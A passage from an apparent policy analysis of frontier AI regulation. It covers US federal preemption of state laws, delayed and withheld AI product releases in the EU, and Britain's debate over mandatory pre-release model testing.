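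Trahan's November summary tries to answer these objections with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. If the new version keeps the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, it would presumably override California's 15-day deadline. Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require evaluators inside the company but demand a less thorough yearly audit, and someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective. A floor would also reduce overlap less, since A's developer would still have to follow every stricter state rule.

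The wording could determine whether any American frontier law applies to B. The FRONTIER Act uses the same compute threshold as the current state laws, so B falls below it. AB 1 would lower California's threshold to 10^25, which would cover B. The July clause would probably block AB 1's rules on audits and reporting, whereas a floor would probably let them stand. California would still face the problem of enforcing its law against a company in China.

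No federal statute overrode the state frontier laws in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee in September, and the full text of Trahan's update had not appeared by November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that does not pass by early January will have to be reintroduced in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue but says a federal standard is possible. Such a law would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

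### Do strict rules keep models away?

Companies have launched several AI products late in the EU. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the public in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and in the EU in May 2024. Apple blamed an EU competition law for delaying Apple Intelligence, which reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after those in the United States.

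In the clearest case of a withheld model, Meta announced in 2024 that it would not release its upcoming image-processing Llama models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about the use of personal data for training. Meta's license then denied EU companies the right to use those models, although the weights were easy to find online. If B's developer made a similar decision, Europeans would have no legal right to use B, but the model would still reach Europe.

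These cases show that EU law can delay AI products, but they are weak evidence against testing frontier models. All began before the AI Act's duties for such models took effect in August 2025, and the companies' stated reasons mostly concerned privacy or competition. Some companies may have been anticipating the Act. The companies also have an interest in blaming regulation for delays that had other causes.

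The Centre for the Governance of AI's figures on delayed and withheld models support the same conclusion. Even if the AI Act caused the whole gap between the EU and Britain, it would account for only 4% of releases.

A government without such a law can also cause delays. In June 2026, the US government caused two that neither company could have planned for by reading a statute. Export controls made Fable 5 unavailable to all customers for 18 days, and a request from the administration delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 by 13 days.

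The British government's argument against mandatory testing is partly about whether British customers could use new models. A's developer would probably not give up a large market to avoid tests it already has to run for the EU, especially if Britain accepted the same report. A developer that had also decided to skip the EU would be harder to persuade to release in Britain.

The other question is whether the AI Security Institute would continue to receive models before release, sometimes without their safeguards. The European cases don't help answer this, because they concern products for customers. A legal duty could secure some access even from unwilling companies, but they might then give testers only what the law required. The EU has a legal right to evaluate models but has not publicly used it, so there is no public evidence yet of how well testing works when companies are forced to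 cooperate.
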